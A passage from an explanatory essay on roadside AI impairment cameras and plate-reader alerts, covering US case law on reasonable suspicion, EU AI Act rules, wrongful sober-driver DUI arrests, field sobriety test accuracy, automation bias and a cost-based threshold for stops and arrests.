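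A rate of 11 per cent is not necessarily enough to justify stopping a flagged driver, even though 1.6 per cent was enough at the checkpoint. The Court accepted the checkpoint because officers followed written guidelines and stopped everyone, so drivers could see others being stopped too. It distinguished this from a roving patrol, which may frighten people on an empty road at night. A flagged driver whom police pull over alone is in much the same position as one stopped by a roving patrol.

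The later case of *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000) also shows that a checkpoint's hit rate does not by itself determine whether it is lawful. Police at drug checkpoints had stopped 1,161 vehicles and made 104 arrests, a hit rate of 9 per cent, but the Court struck the programme down because its main purpose was ordinary crime control rather than road safety.

Under *Sitz*, cameras could play a smaller role at checkpoints. The Court said that police may need individual suspicion to keep a driver for further sobriety tests, and a flag from a camera half a mile before the checkpoint could contribute to that suspicion. State law can still prohibit checkpoints, as in Michigan, where the state supreme court held in 1993 that they violated the state constitution.

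The third case, *Navarette v. California*, helps supporters of cameras most. A woman called the emergency number and reported that a pickup truck had run her off the road. An officer found the truck, followed it for about five minutes without seeing any bad driving, and stopped it anyway. By five votes to four, the U.S. Supreme Court (2014) held that he had reasonable suspicion of drunk driving. The majority listed driving that usually justifies a stop, such as weaving all over the road, crossing the centre line and driving in the median. It also ruled that police need not rule out innocent explanations, including the one the truck's occupants offered, that an unruly child might have distracted the driver.

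So police can base suspicion on driving the officer did not see. But the majority first asked whether the caller was reliable. She had seen the driving herself, had apparently reported it within minutes, and had used a system that can trace people who make false reports. A camera also records the driving as it happens, and it can't make a deliberately false report. Its weakness is that it can misjudge the driving, and a court can assess that risk only if somebody has measured the camera's errors.

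The content of the report mattered too. The Court thought that a stop for not wearing a seatbelt or for slightly exceeding the speed limit would be constitutionally suspect if the only purpose was to look for drunk driving. An alert that a car crossed the centre line twice is close to what the Court accepted, but an abnormality score of 0.83 is not. The majority called the facts a "close case". Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, thought that five minutes of faultless driving should have weakened the officer's suspicion. Officers waiting beyond a camera will often see faultless driving too.

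The closest precedent for a stop prompted by a computer is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kansas v. Glover* (2020). A deputy entered a pickup's number plate into a database and learned that the state had revoked the registered owner's driving licence. He saw no bad driving, but assumed that the owner was at the wheel and stopped the truck. The Court upheld the stop by 8 votes to 1, as SCOTUSblog's *Kansas v. Glover* records, because the deputy had no information suggesting that someone else was driving. The majority thought the inference was common sense and added that reasonable suspicion can fall well short of 51 per cent accuracy.

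That helps anyone defending a low hit rate, but the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS* (2020) notes that the Court called its decision narrow. Sotomayor (2020), the only dissenter, objected that it reduced the state's burden of proof. She feared that reasoning from probabilities could lead to stops based only on a demographic profile. *Kansas v. Glover* (Saltzburg, 2020), a law professor's response to the ruling, highlights a concurrence by Justice Elena Kagan, who would let drivers challenge such a stop with evidence of how often similar stops find an offender, which for an impairment camera is the hit rate.

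### Does 11 per cent amount to reasonable suspicion?

At the imaginary camera site, 11 per cent of flagged drivers are over the limit. This is arguably enough for reasonable suspicion, because the Court has never set a minimum percentage, has said the standard is well below 51 per cent, and does not require police to rule out innocent causes. A flag is also based on how the particular car is moving, whereas the deputy in *Glover* relied on a record about the owner.

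The usual signs of drunk driving, however, are much better evidence than a camera flag that is wrong eight times in nine. *Navarette* relied partly on *The Visual Detection of DWI Motorists*, NHTSA's guide for patrol officers, which estimates that a driver who has trouble keeping a proper lane position at night has a 50 to 75 per cent chance of being at or over 0.08. Those estimates come from drivers whom officers had chosen to stop, so they may not apply to everyone who drifts, but the signs the Court accepted are still much stronger evidence than the camera's flags.

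Critics also object that a percentage describes a group, not a person. Suppose that 11 per cent of drivers leaving a certain bar at 1 a.m. are over the limit. American courts have generally refused to treat leaving a bar late at night as enough for a stop, even though that percentage might match the camera's. If 11 per cent is not enough to stop the bar's customers, it is hard to see why the figure alone should be enough when it comes from a camera. But the camera has also recorded what the particular car did, so the legal argument should rest on that behaviour.

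The hit rate also varies with the share of drivers on the road who are impaired, so a flag could support a stop at 1 a.m. on a Saturday but not at 10 a.m. on a Tuesday. Officers already treat the hour as one reason for suspicion, but to use flags this way, a police force would have to know the hit rate for each place and time.

An unexplained flag raises a separate problem, because *Prouse* requires suspicion that an officer can put into words, and "the computer flagged it" does not describe the driving. Under *United States v. Hensley* (1985), an officer may act on another department's bulletin if the people who issued it had reasonable suspicion. If no human has looked at the clip, the officer has no one else's suspicion to rely on. Sending the clip with the alert would largely solve this, since the officer could then describe the weaving in court, and the software would only have directed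 him to it. He could also ignore clips that show nothing suspicious.

In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a drug-sniffing dog's certification or good results in controlled tests can make its alert trustworthy enough to justify a search, though the defendant may challenge that evidence. An impairment camera could qualify in the same way. But controlled tests cannot measure the hit rate on a particular road, and the Swiss experiments described earlier would be poor support for certifying one.

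An unreviewed flag with an 11 per cent chance of being correct is therefore unlikely to justify a stop, while a late-night clip of a car crossing the centre line probably would. Judges may seldom have to decide the question, because *Whren v. United States* (1996) allows police to stop a car for any traffic violation they observe, whatever their real motive, and cars that weave often break some rule. Police could act on the flag, wait for a small violation and give only the violation as the reason.

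### Stops based on number-plate records

American police already do something like this with cameras that read number plates. *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns* (Stanley, 2026), an October article for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describes software that searches records of where cars have been and reports journeys that look suspicious. The software does not assess how anyone is driving.

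One of the people stopped was Grace Knowles, a woman in her twenties from Virginia who was on a road trip in September 2025. An officer stopped her between New Orleans and Florida, saying she had stayed too long in the left lane. By her account, he asked for proof that she had been in New Orleans, relaxed when she showed him a pamphlet from a whiskey museum, and then told her that a scan of her plate had shown suspicious travel patterns. He showed her a map of where cameras had photographed her car. The system had no record of her in New Orleans, and he had taken this gap in camera coverage as a sign that she was lying.

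The ACLU contrasts this with the older use of plate readers to look for cars that police already suspect. It names Flock Safety, a large supplier of the cameras, but does not establish that Flock's software prompted the stop, and suggests that a Border Patrol programme may have. *Newsweek* asked Flock for comment on the ACLU's report and printed no reply, but *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law* (Greenwood, 2026) reports the company's earlier statement that its alerts on vehicles seen in several states help to uncover trafficking and organised retail theft.

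In August, Flock also announced stricter safeguards that cut the default storage of data to seven days and make misuse detection compulsory for every customer, according to Flock Safety's *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*. In November, the company supported state laws on its cameras but opposed requiring police to get a warrant, according to TechSpot's *Flock backs state rules for its license plate cameras* (2026). Shorter storage would limit the travel history that software can analyse, but it would not settle whether a pattern of lawful journeys is a reason to stop someone.

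A Texas case has tested the stated reason for a traffic stop but not the travel pattern that prompted it. In March 2022, a Bexar County deputy pulled Alek Schott over for drifting out of his lane on the way home from a work trip. Federal officials had alerted the local police because Schott had driven from Houston to a small town and back the next day. County officers kept him for more than an hour and searched his truck, but found nothing. According to Schott's lawsuit, described in Reason's *Cops used AI surveillance to detain an innocent Texas driver* (2026), the deputy told him that searches end that way "nine times out of ten". That is about the same hit rate as the imaginary camera's, for a much longer and more intrusive encounter.

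On 28 September 2026 a federal jury found the county liable. *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* (Putman, 2026) reports that the verdict centred on evidence that the lane violation never happened and that the stop resulted from a county policy or custom. The jury did not have to decide whether an unusual journey can justify a stop.

Schott's own dashcam showed that he had stayed in his lane. Impairment cameras check for lane drifting, the fault the deputy invented, so their footage could protect drivers from false accusations as well as lead to stops, if police keep it and drivers can get it.

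Challenges to the cameras themselves have had less success. In October 2026 a California judge dismissed a lawsuit over San José's network of more than 500 plate readers, which police search without warrants (Menconi, 2026, *Judge hands San Jose win in license plate reader case*). The judge followed an earlier ruling that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy on public streets. The plaintiffs can appeal, and a separate federal case is under way. If other courts agree, American law will restrict impairment cameras mainly at the point where police stop the car.

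### The flag in court

On a charge of driving over the limit, the flag matters only if the defence disputes the stop. If an American judge finds that police lacked reasonable suspicion, the judge will usually exclude the evidence they gathered afterwards, and a drunk driver may go free. British and Australian courts have been more willing to admit evidence that police obtained unlawfully. In *Fox v Chief Constable of Gwent* (1985), the House of Lords accepted a breath reading even though the police had arrested the driver unlawfully. In *Bunning v Cross* (1978), Australia's High Court told judges to weigh the unlawfulness against the public interest in convicting, and admitted a breath reading.

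In an impairment case, the prosecution might want to use the flag itself as evidence. Magistrates or jurors can watch a clip of a car wandering across the road and judge it for themselves, but the score is harder to admit. American federal courts and many state courts require a judge to consider whether a scientific method has been tested and what its known error rate is. Since most of the imaginary camera's flags are wrong, a flag would add little to a case that already had the clip and a breath test.

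The defence would want the software, the number of flags, the number of stops and the results. *State v. Chun* (2008) is a precedent for access to the code. New Jersey's supreme court considered a breath-testing machine only after experts had examined its source code and found faults, and then accepted the machine's readings subject to conditions. Access to a machine-learning system's code would be less helpful, because nobody can tell from a list of 580 weights how often the system is wrong on a given road. That could be worked out from the stop records, but only if police log every flag, including the ones they ignore.

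Defendants also have to know that a flag existed before they can challenge it. Reason's *Mass Surveillance Is Powering a New Era of Pretextual Traffic Stops* (2025) reports that police often conceal the true reason for stops prompted by surveillance, even from courts. Nebraska deputies said they stopped the filmmaker Seth Ferranti because his pickup wobbled onto the hard shoulder, and they then found more than 400 pounds of marijuana. At trial, his lawyers used plate-reader evidence to question the deputies' explanation for the stop, according to Reason's *Was It a Coincidental Traffic Stop or AI-Powered Surveillance?* (2026).

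Sober drivers have even less access to this information. Police do not charge them, so there is no trial at which they can ask for the error rate. Schott had to sue to learn why he had been stopped.

### European Union rules

The EU's AI Act, which took effect in stages from 2025, classes certain police uses of AI as high-risk, including profiling people to detect crime. EU law defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects such as behaviour or movements. Using a roadside camera to score someone's driving probably counts as profiling if police can link the score to a person, for instance through the number plate.

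The supplier of a high-risk system must test it, keep technical records, design it for human oversight and state its accuracy in the instructions. Anyone significantly affected by a decision based on the system can ask for an explanation. The accuracy figures go to the police force that uses the system, but not automatically to the drivers it flags. The Act does not set a minimum hit rate.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as police cameras, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in many regulated products. A ban on using only profiling or personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime has applied since 2 February 2025. An impairment camera probably falls outside the ban because it responds to driving that is already happening.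 Software that picks out drivers by their travel patterns is more likely to be covered.

The EU's Law Enforcement Directive, which member states had to put into national law by May 2018, covers police use of personal data. It forbids decisions based solely on automated processing that have an adverse legal effect on people or significantly affect them, unless national law authorises the decision and provides safeguards, including a right to human intervention. An automatic fine for a flag would clearly be such a decision, but a stop that an officer chooses to make probably would not.

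If officers stopped every car the software flagged, the flag itself could count as an automated decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision because lenders relied on it so heavily. The case arose under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general privacy law, but the reasoning could extend to the police. To avoid this, a force needs reviewers who look at the clips and sometimes reject them.

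In-car systems come under different rules because the AI Act leaves most requirements for cars to vehicle safety law, which already requires new cars to have drowsiness and distraction warnings. Those systems must process data in a closed loop inside the car, delete it immediately afterwards and never make it available to third parties. If alcohol detection is added on the same terms, a European car could warn a drunk driver but not report them to the police.

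## What false positives and misses cost

A false positive delays a sober driver by a few minutes if the officer clears her at the roadside. If the officer arrests her, she can spend a night in jail, have to pay a lawyer and perhaps lose her job. Police do not seem to have arrested any sober driver because of an impairment camera, so the evidence on these harms comes from drivers whom officers stopped on their own judgment.

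### What an arrest costs a sober driver

A Tennessee state trooper pulled over Stephanie Fair, a former pop singer, in Nashville because she had not moved over for an emergency vehicle, and said he could smell alcohol. She told him repeatedly that she did not drink, but he gave her field sobriety tests and arrested her for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs (DUI). She went to jail and agreed to a blood test, which months later showed no alcohol, according to WTVF's *Tennessee DUI arrests questioned after hundreds test zero for alcohol*. By then, details of her arrest had spread widely online. A roadside breath test could have shown within a minute that there was no alcohol on her breath.

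Another driver, a retired FBI employee in Knoxville, says in a lawsuit that she spent a night in jail and had to fit an ignition interlock, though tests found no alcohol or drugs in her system (Boing Boing, *Another Tennessee "DUI" case with no alcohol ends in lawsuit*, 2026). A third Tennessee woman got her charge thrown out but told reporters that she "ended up broke", according to MotorBiscuit. SlashGear's *State Admits 'Sober DUI' Arrests Are Far More Common Than Claimed* reports that a couple lost custody of their children over a similar arrest in March 2025.

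In Tennessee, sober drivers can recover legal fees or lost wages only by suing. The state agreed in November 2026 to pay Fair $70,000, and another sober driver received $75,000 (Focal News, *Tennessee Highway Patrol to pay $70,000 to settle lawsuit from sober driver*, 2026). An Iowa jury awarded about $105,000 to a student whom police arrested although his breath test showed no alcohol (星島日報, *愛荷華州牛頓市學生遭警無理拘捕酒駕 陪審團裁定賠償逾10萬美元*, 2026). The largest of these sums, $500,000, went to a man in Colorado in a case about an officer who allegedly falsified data and ran sobriety tests incorrectly (Krystal 93, *Man falsely accused of DUI gets $500,000 in settlement with Fort Collins*, 2026).

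These sums are a poor guide to the typical loss, because few people sue. Sober drivers have filed about 30 such lawsuits in Tennessee since 2024, while about 2,500 drivers have had negative blood tests since 2017, according to Guessing Headlights' *78-Year-Old Nashville Veteran Gets 5-Digit Settlement After Sober DUI Arrest*. People with the worst experiences or the strongest video evidence are probably more likely to sue.

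### How often police arrest sober drivers

Tennessee's state crime laboratory received nearly 17,000 blood samples in 2024 and found no alcohol or other intoxicant in 419 of them, or about 2.5 per cent. Police made 20,941 DUI arrests that year, according to Moneywise, so the 419 were 2 per cent of all arrests. The laboratory's parent agency first counted 609 such cases for 2017 to 2023, then admitted that it had missed many. The total since 2017 is 2,547, according to Carscoops, which implies that the true figure for 2017 to 2023 was more than three times the agency's first count.

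Some of the 419 may have been unfit to drive, because blood tests do not detect every substance. But the count leaves out sober drivers who never gave blood, and drivers who had drunk a little but were under the limit and driving safely. The chief of the highway patrol defends the arrests, saying every review has found evidence, such as slurred speech, watery eyes or poor results on sobriety tests. Two former troopers say superiors pressed them to make arrests, which the patrol denies.

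Honolulu's figures come from a lawsuit, so the police may dispute them. ACLU of Hawai‘i's *Class Action Complaint for Injunctive and Declaratory Relief* (2025) alleges that city police arrested 127 people from 2022 to 2024 whose alcohol tests read 0.000, though the organisation's press release says 129. The number rose from 28 in 2022 to 58 in 2024, when the force made 1,509 impaired-driving arrests. Police released 88 per cent of the 127 without charge, and prosecutors charged only three with drug-driving. For three officers, between 25 and 32 per cent of the people they arrested and breath-tested in 2024 had no alcohol in their breath.

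The complaint blames incentives, alleging that a "one-and-done" practice let night-shift officers go home on full pay after a single arrest and that the force used arrest totals to justify federal grants. If that is right, the practice increased both false positives and misses, because an officer who arrested a sober driver at 10:30 p.m. was off the road for the rest of the night. After the lawsuit, the police said they would review all their impaired-driving arrests, according to CBS News' *Honolulu police arresting sober drivers to rack up DUI arrests, ACLU alleges*.

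Officers would use impairment cameras under whatever incentives their police force already gives them. If the force rewards arrests, an alert is another reason to arrest the driver.

### When a breath test of zero does not end the case

An officer may suspect drugs even when a driver's breath test reads zero. Katelyn Ebner was driving home from her job as a server at a bar in Cobb County, Georgia, when an officer stopped her for crossing the centre line. She passed a breath test, but the officer, who had taken a short course in recognising drug use, decided that she had been using marijuana and arrested her, according to Merry Jane. She lost her permit to serve alcohol.

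Ebner spent about ten hours in jail, her blood test was negative for marijuana, and the prosecutor dropped the charge four months later, according to ACLU of Georgia's *Ebner v Cobb First Amended Complaint* (2017). Two other drivers joined her in suing the county, and a fourth joined later. The arrests stayed on the first three drivers' public records, according to ACLU of Georgia's *Cobb County Police Department Arrested and Jailed Innocent Georgians*. A federal judge ruled for the police in the *Ebner v Cobb Order Granting Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia, 2020), and the drivers appealed.

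A roadside camera could likewise direct an officer to a tired server who passes the breath test, and the officer might then look for another explanation for her driving. The county has since reduced the harm from this mistake. According to The Reveal's *The Drug Whisperer*, its officers now give suspected drug-drivers a citation instead of jailing them, at least until the laboratory results arrive.

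English police can follow a clear breath test with a saliva test for cannabis and cocaine. The saliva test shows that a drug is present, but the offence depends on how much of it is in the blood. Devon & Cornwall Police's *Freedom of Information (FOI) Act request* (2026) reports 2,173 roadside drug tests and 634 resulting arrests in 2025, and 220 positive results that ended without a charge. These figures can't be used to calculate an error rate, because some of December's laboratory results were still missing and the reply does not make clear whether the 220 are among the 634.

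### How accurate field sobriety tests are

American officers often use three standard tests at the roadside. The driver follows a moving pen with her eyes while the officer checks whether they jerk, then walks heel to toe along a line and back, and then stands on one leg. The officer counts the mistakes.

Stuster and Burns (1998), in *Validation of the Standardized Field Sobriety Test Battery at BACs Below 0.10 Percent*, studied 297 drivers whom police had stopped in San Diego. The officers correctly judged whether a driver's blood alcohol concentration was at or above 0.08 per cent in 91 per cent of cases. But 72 per cent of the drivers were over that limit, so most of the correct judgements were about them. Of the 83 drivers under the limit, the officers wrongly judged 24, or 29 per cent, to be over it. Many of the 83 had probably been drinking, which makes them harder to judge than drivers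 who have had no alcohol.

A randomised trial published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in 2023 gave cannabis users either the drug or a placebo to smoke. Officers classified 49.2 per cent of the sober placebo group as impaired, according to Moneywise, compared with 81 per cent of the group that had smoked the drug. The tests did distinguish the groups to some extent, but people who had smoked the drug were only about 1.6 times as likely to fail as those who had smoked the placebo. The officers knew that they were working on a cannabis trial, which probably made them readier to see impairment.

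If officers gave these tests to the drivers whom the imaginary camera flags, and were as accurate as the officers in San Diego, 71 per cent of the drivers who failed would not be over the limit. The real figure could be higher, because whatever made a sober driver weave, such as exhaustion or a bad back, could also make her stumble on the line.

### Whether a flag would make officers trust weak signs

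An officer who receives an alert expects to meet a drunk driver, just as officers in the cannabis trial expected to meet drugged people. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when better evidence contradicts it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students do a simulated flight task and gave some of them a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid gave wrong advice, these students often followed it even though reliable instruments showed it was wrong. They also missed problems the aid failed to report.

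Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment with police officers and impairment flags. The arrest records show how easily expectations can sway an officer's reading of the usual signs. According to the Honolulu complaint, officers wrote that they had smelled alcohol on all three named drivers, each of whom blew 0.000. The lawsuit alleges that officers made up such observations, but some may have honestly smelled what they expected to, and a flag would make that more likely.

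Officers might learn to ignore a camera that is wrong eight times in nine, so automation bias is a greater danger when the machine is usually right. If 90 per cent of flagged drivers were drunk, officers might hardly check each driver for themselves, and a force that bought better software could wrongly arrest a larger share of the sober drivers it stopped. Forces could reduce this risk by sending officers the clip without the words "suspected drunk driver" and requiring a failed breath test before any arrest for alcohol.

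### When the breath test is wrong

That safeguard depends on accurate breath-testing machines. In Massachusetts, the state office that certified the machines withheld records of failed calibrations. In *Commonwealth v. Hallinan* (2023), the state's highest court held that this misconduct had violated the due process rights of about 27,000 defendants. People who pleaded guilty or were convicted on readings from the Alcotest 9510 between June 2011 and 18 April 2019 can ask to reopen their cases without having to prove the misconduct again.

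The 27,000 people were not necessarily innocent. The court said only that the misconduct had potentially led to inaccurate convictions, and most of the readings may have been correct. Defendants who challenge their convictions can also lose. The Massachusetts Appeals Court (2025) upheld the conviction of a man who had driven into a house and admitted drinking, because the other evidence was overwhelming. But nobody can now establish which readings were wrong. *Court ruling raises questions about tens of thousands of Mass OUI cases*, by the Boston television station WHDH, quotes a man who pleaded guilty in 2019 on what followed: "No work. No job. No money."

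Cameras could lead to more wrongful convictions by sending more drivers to badly calibrated breath-testing machines at police stations. They are likely to flag many people who have drunk but are under the limit, as the Swiss track software did. Where the limit is 0.08, a machine that reads 0.02 too high would put a driver at 0.07 over it, but not a driver at zero.

### Who bears the errors

Disabled and older drivers are at a disadvantage in the walking and balance tests. The Tennessee woman who ended up broke failed them because of chronic knee pain. According to Guessing Headlights, a middle-school teacher with a hip replacement failed the walking test, lost part-time work and settled for $5,000, and a 78-year-old veteran settled for $90,000. One of three men now suing the highway patrol is a 70-year-old farmer whom a trooper stopped in nearly 100-degree (38°C) heat (El-Yaouti, 2026, *Three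 Men Sue Tennessee Highway Patrol Over DUI Arrests*). A driver whose illness affects her steering may set off the camera and then fail the test that should have cleared her.

People who work at night drive past cameras at the hours when police expect drunk drivers. Bar staff are especially likely to be wrongly suspected, because they drive home at closing time, smell of drinks they served, and truthfully say they have come from a bar. The Honolulu complaint alleges that officers often arrested drivers after learning they had come from somewhere that might have served alcohol.

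*A Large-Scale Analysis of Racial Disparities in Police Stops Across the United States* (Pierson, Simoiu and colleagues, 2020) examined nearly 100 million traffic stops. Black drivers made up a smaller share of the drivers stopped after dark, when officers cannot easily see a driver's race, which suggests that some officers take race into account in daylight. A roadside camera that scores only a car's movement cannot take race into account, so it could make the choice of cars fairer. But police would still choose where to put the camera. If they put it in a mostly black district, residents there would bear most of the false positives, even if the software treated every car alike. Officers would also still decide which of the stopped drivers to question further.

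### How a wrongful stop affects later behaviour

Researchers on procedural justice study whether people obey the law more when they think the police treat them fairly. Tyler, Fagan and Geller (2014), in *Street Stops and Police Legitimacy*, surveyed young men in New York and found that those who had been stopped more often, or in ways they thought unfair, saw the police as less legitimate. Men who saw the police as less legitimate also reported more offending. A survey like this cannot show whether the stops or the offending came first, since the police may be more likely to stop people who offend more.

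Two randomised trials tested whether the way officers conduct roadside checks affects drivers' views of the police. *Procedural Justice, Routine Encounters and Citizen Perceptions of Police* (Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues, 2012) reports a trial in Queensland that randomly assigned 60 breath-testing operations to run as usual or to use a script in which officers explained the test and invited drivers' views. Drivers who heard the script thought better of the police, though only about 13 per cent of drivers returned the questionnaire. *Enhancing Public Trust and Police Legitimacy During Road Traffic Encounters* (MacQueen and Bradford, 2015) reports a trial of a similar approach in Scotland, where drivers' trust and satisfaction fell compared with ordinary stops.

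Neither trial measured whether drivers later drove drunk. Both also took place in operations that stopped many people, so drivers could see that police had not singled them out. A sober driver flagged by a computer may take the stop more personally, and it is harder to explain politely that software flagged someone as drunk than that police are testing everyone.

### What a miss costs

A false positive from an impairment camera causes harm that would not otherwise have happened, whereas a drunk driver the camera misses carries on as he would have without it. Misses can also cause harm, however, if people rely on the system. A drinker whose car starts normally may take that as a sign that he is fit to drive, and a police force may cut its patrols because it has bought cameras.

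NHTSA puts the cost to society of deaths in alcohol-impaired crashes at about $165 billion in 2023. The figure seems to come from multiplying the 12,429 deaths by 94 per cent, the agency's estimate of the share of such crashes that alcohol helps cause, and then by about $14.1 million for each death. It leaves out injuries and damage to property. Dividing the total by the 127 million impaired trips that Americans reported in 2020 gives about $1,300 a trip. There was about one death for every 10,000 trips, so the cost comes from a very small share of them.

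The average cost per trip is a rough estimate. People probably under-report drunken trips, which would make the true cost per trip lower, while counting injuries would make it higher. A driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.20 is far more dangerous than one at 0.08, and a camera that detects weaving probably catches more drivers near 0.20. If so, the trips it could stop are more dangerous than average.

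### When acting is worth the risk of error

These prices make it possible to work out how sure the police should be before they act. Let p be the probability that a driver is guilty, C1 the cost of acting against an innocent driver and C2 the cost of failing to act against a guilty one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1, and holding back has an expected cost of p × C2. Acting is cheaper when

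p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If a mistaken stop costs $30 ($20 for the driver's time and annoyance and $10 for police time) and a miss costs $1,300, a stop is worth making when the probability of guilt is above 30 / 1,330, or about 2 per cent. If a mistaken arrest costs $5,000, the threshold for an arrest is 5,000 / 6,300, or about 79 per cent. The table also shows the thresholds if a miss costs half or twice as much, and if a mistaken arrest costs $70,000, the amount of Fair's settlement.

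| Cost of a miss | $30 stop | $5,000 arrest | $70,000 arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $650 | 4.4% | 88% | 99% |
| $1,300 | 2.3% | 79% | 98% |
| $2,600 | 1.1% | 66% | 96% |

Of the drivers the imaginary camera flags, 11 per cent are over the limit, which is enough to justify a stop on every row of the table but not an arrest on any of them. Among flagged drivers who fail field sobriety tests, the share rises to about 29 per cent, still far too low for an arrest. If a handheld breath test fails 95 per cent of over-limit drivers and wrongly fails 1 in 100 of the others, 92 per cent of the flagged drivers who fail it are over the limit. That is enough to justify an arrest that costs $5,000 but not one that costs $70,000, so police have good reason to keep arrests short and to run the evidential test quickly.

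The formula includes only two choices, arresting the driver or letting them drive on, but an officer who is unsure can also let the driver's friend drive or call a taxi. Either option prevents most of the harm from the trip without a night in jail, so an arrest needs a stronger justification than the table implies.

### What the calculation leaves out

The rule leaves out deterrence, because $1,300 is only the harm that one driver would do on one trip. Only about 0.3 per cent of Canberra's breath tests found a drink-driver, so under the rule, police there would stop testing at $30 a test, although Australian breath testing is among the best-supported measures against drink-driving. Adding the value of deterrence to the benefits would fix this. Each Canberra test costs about $26 more than the benefit the rule counts, so at NHTSA's value for a life, the tests would pay for themselves if they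 prevented one death for every 540,000 tests. The same calculation can't be done for impairment cameras until someone measures how many drivers they deter. Mistakes can also weaken deterrence, as the earlier model of punishing innocent people showed, but a short stop followed by a breath test weakens it very little.

A more basic objection is that a night in a cell cannot be equated with a $5,000 bill. The rule would let police arrest people at a threshold where 21 in every 100 are innocent, and would accept their imprisonment for the sake of safer roads. One reply is to raise C1. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means C1 is ten times C2, the threshold is 10 / 11, or 91 per cent. People who think that no sum can represent liberty can instead use the rule only to choose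 among lawful police actions. American law alone would be a weak limit here, because police can arrest on probable cause. The courts have never attached a percentage to that standard, but lawyers commonly place it at or below 50 per cent.

The calculation also combines one group's losses with another group's gains. A sober driver whom police wrongly arrest is harmed, while the person who would have died in a crash benefits. If errors were random, each sober driver would trade a small risk of a wrongful stop for a lower risk of being killed, which many would think fair. But errors repeatedly affect the same people, such as night workers and drivers with unusual eyes, who get no more safety than anyone else.

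Compensation would move some of that cost to the public, which gets the benefit. Fair's lawyer, Ben Raybin, has proposed a fixed payment, without a lawsuit, for anyone whose blood test comes back clean. If the money came out of police budgets, forces would also have a financial reason to breath-test drivers before arresting them. Paying $5,000 to each of Tennessee's 419 such drivers in 2024 would have cost about $2.1 million. Paying each of them what Fair received would have cost about $29 million, roughly the value NHTSA places on two deaths.
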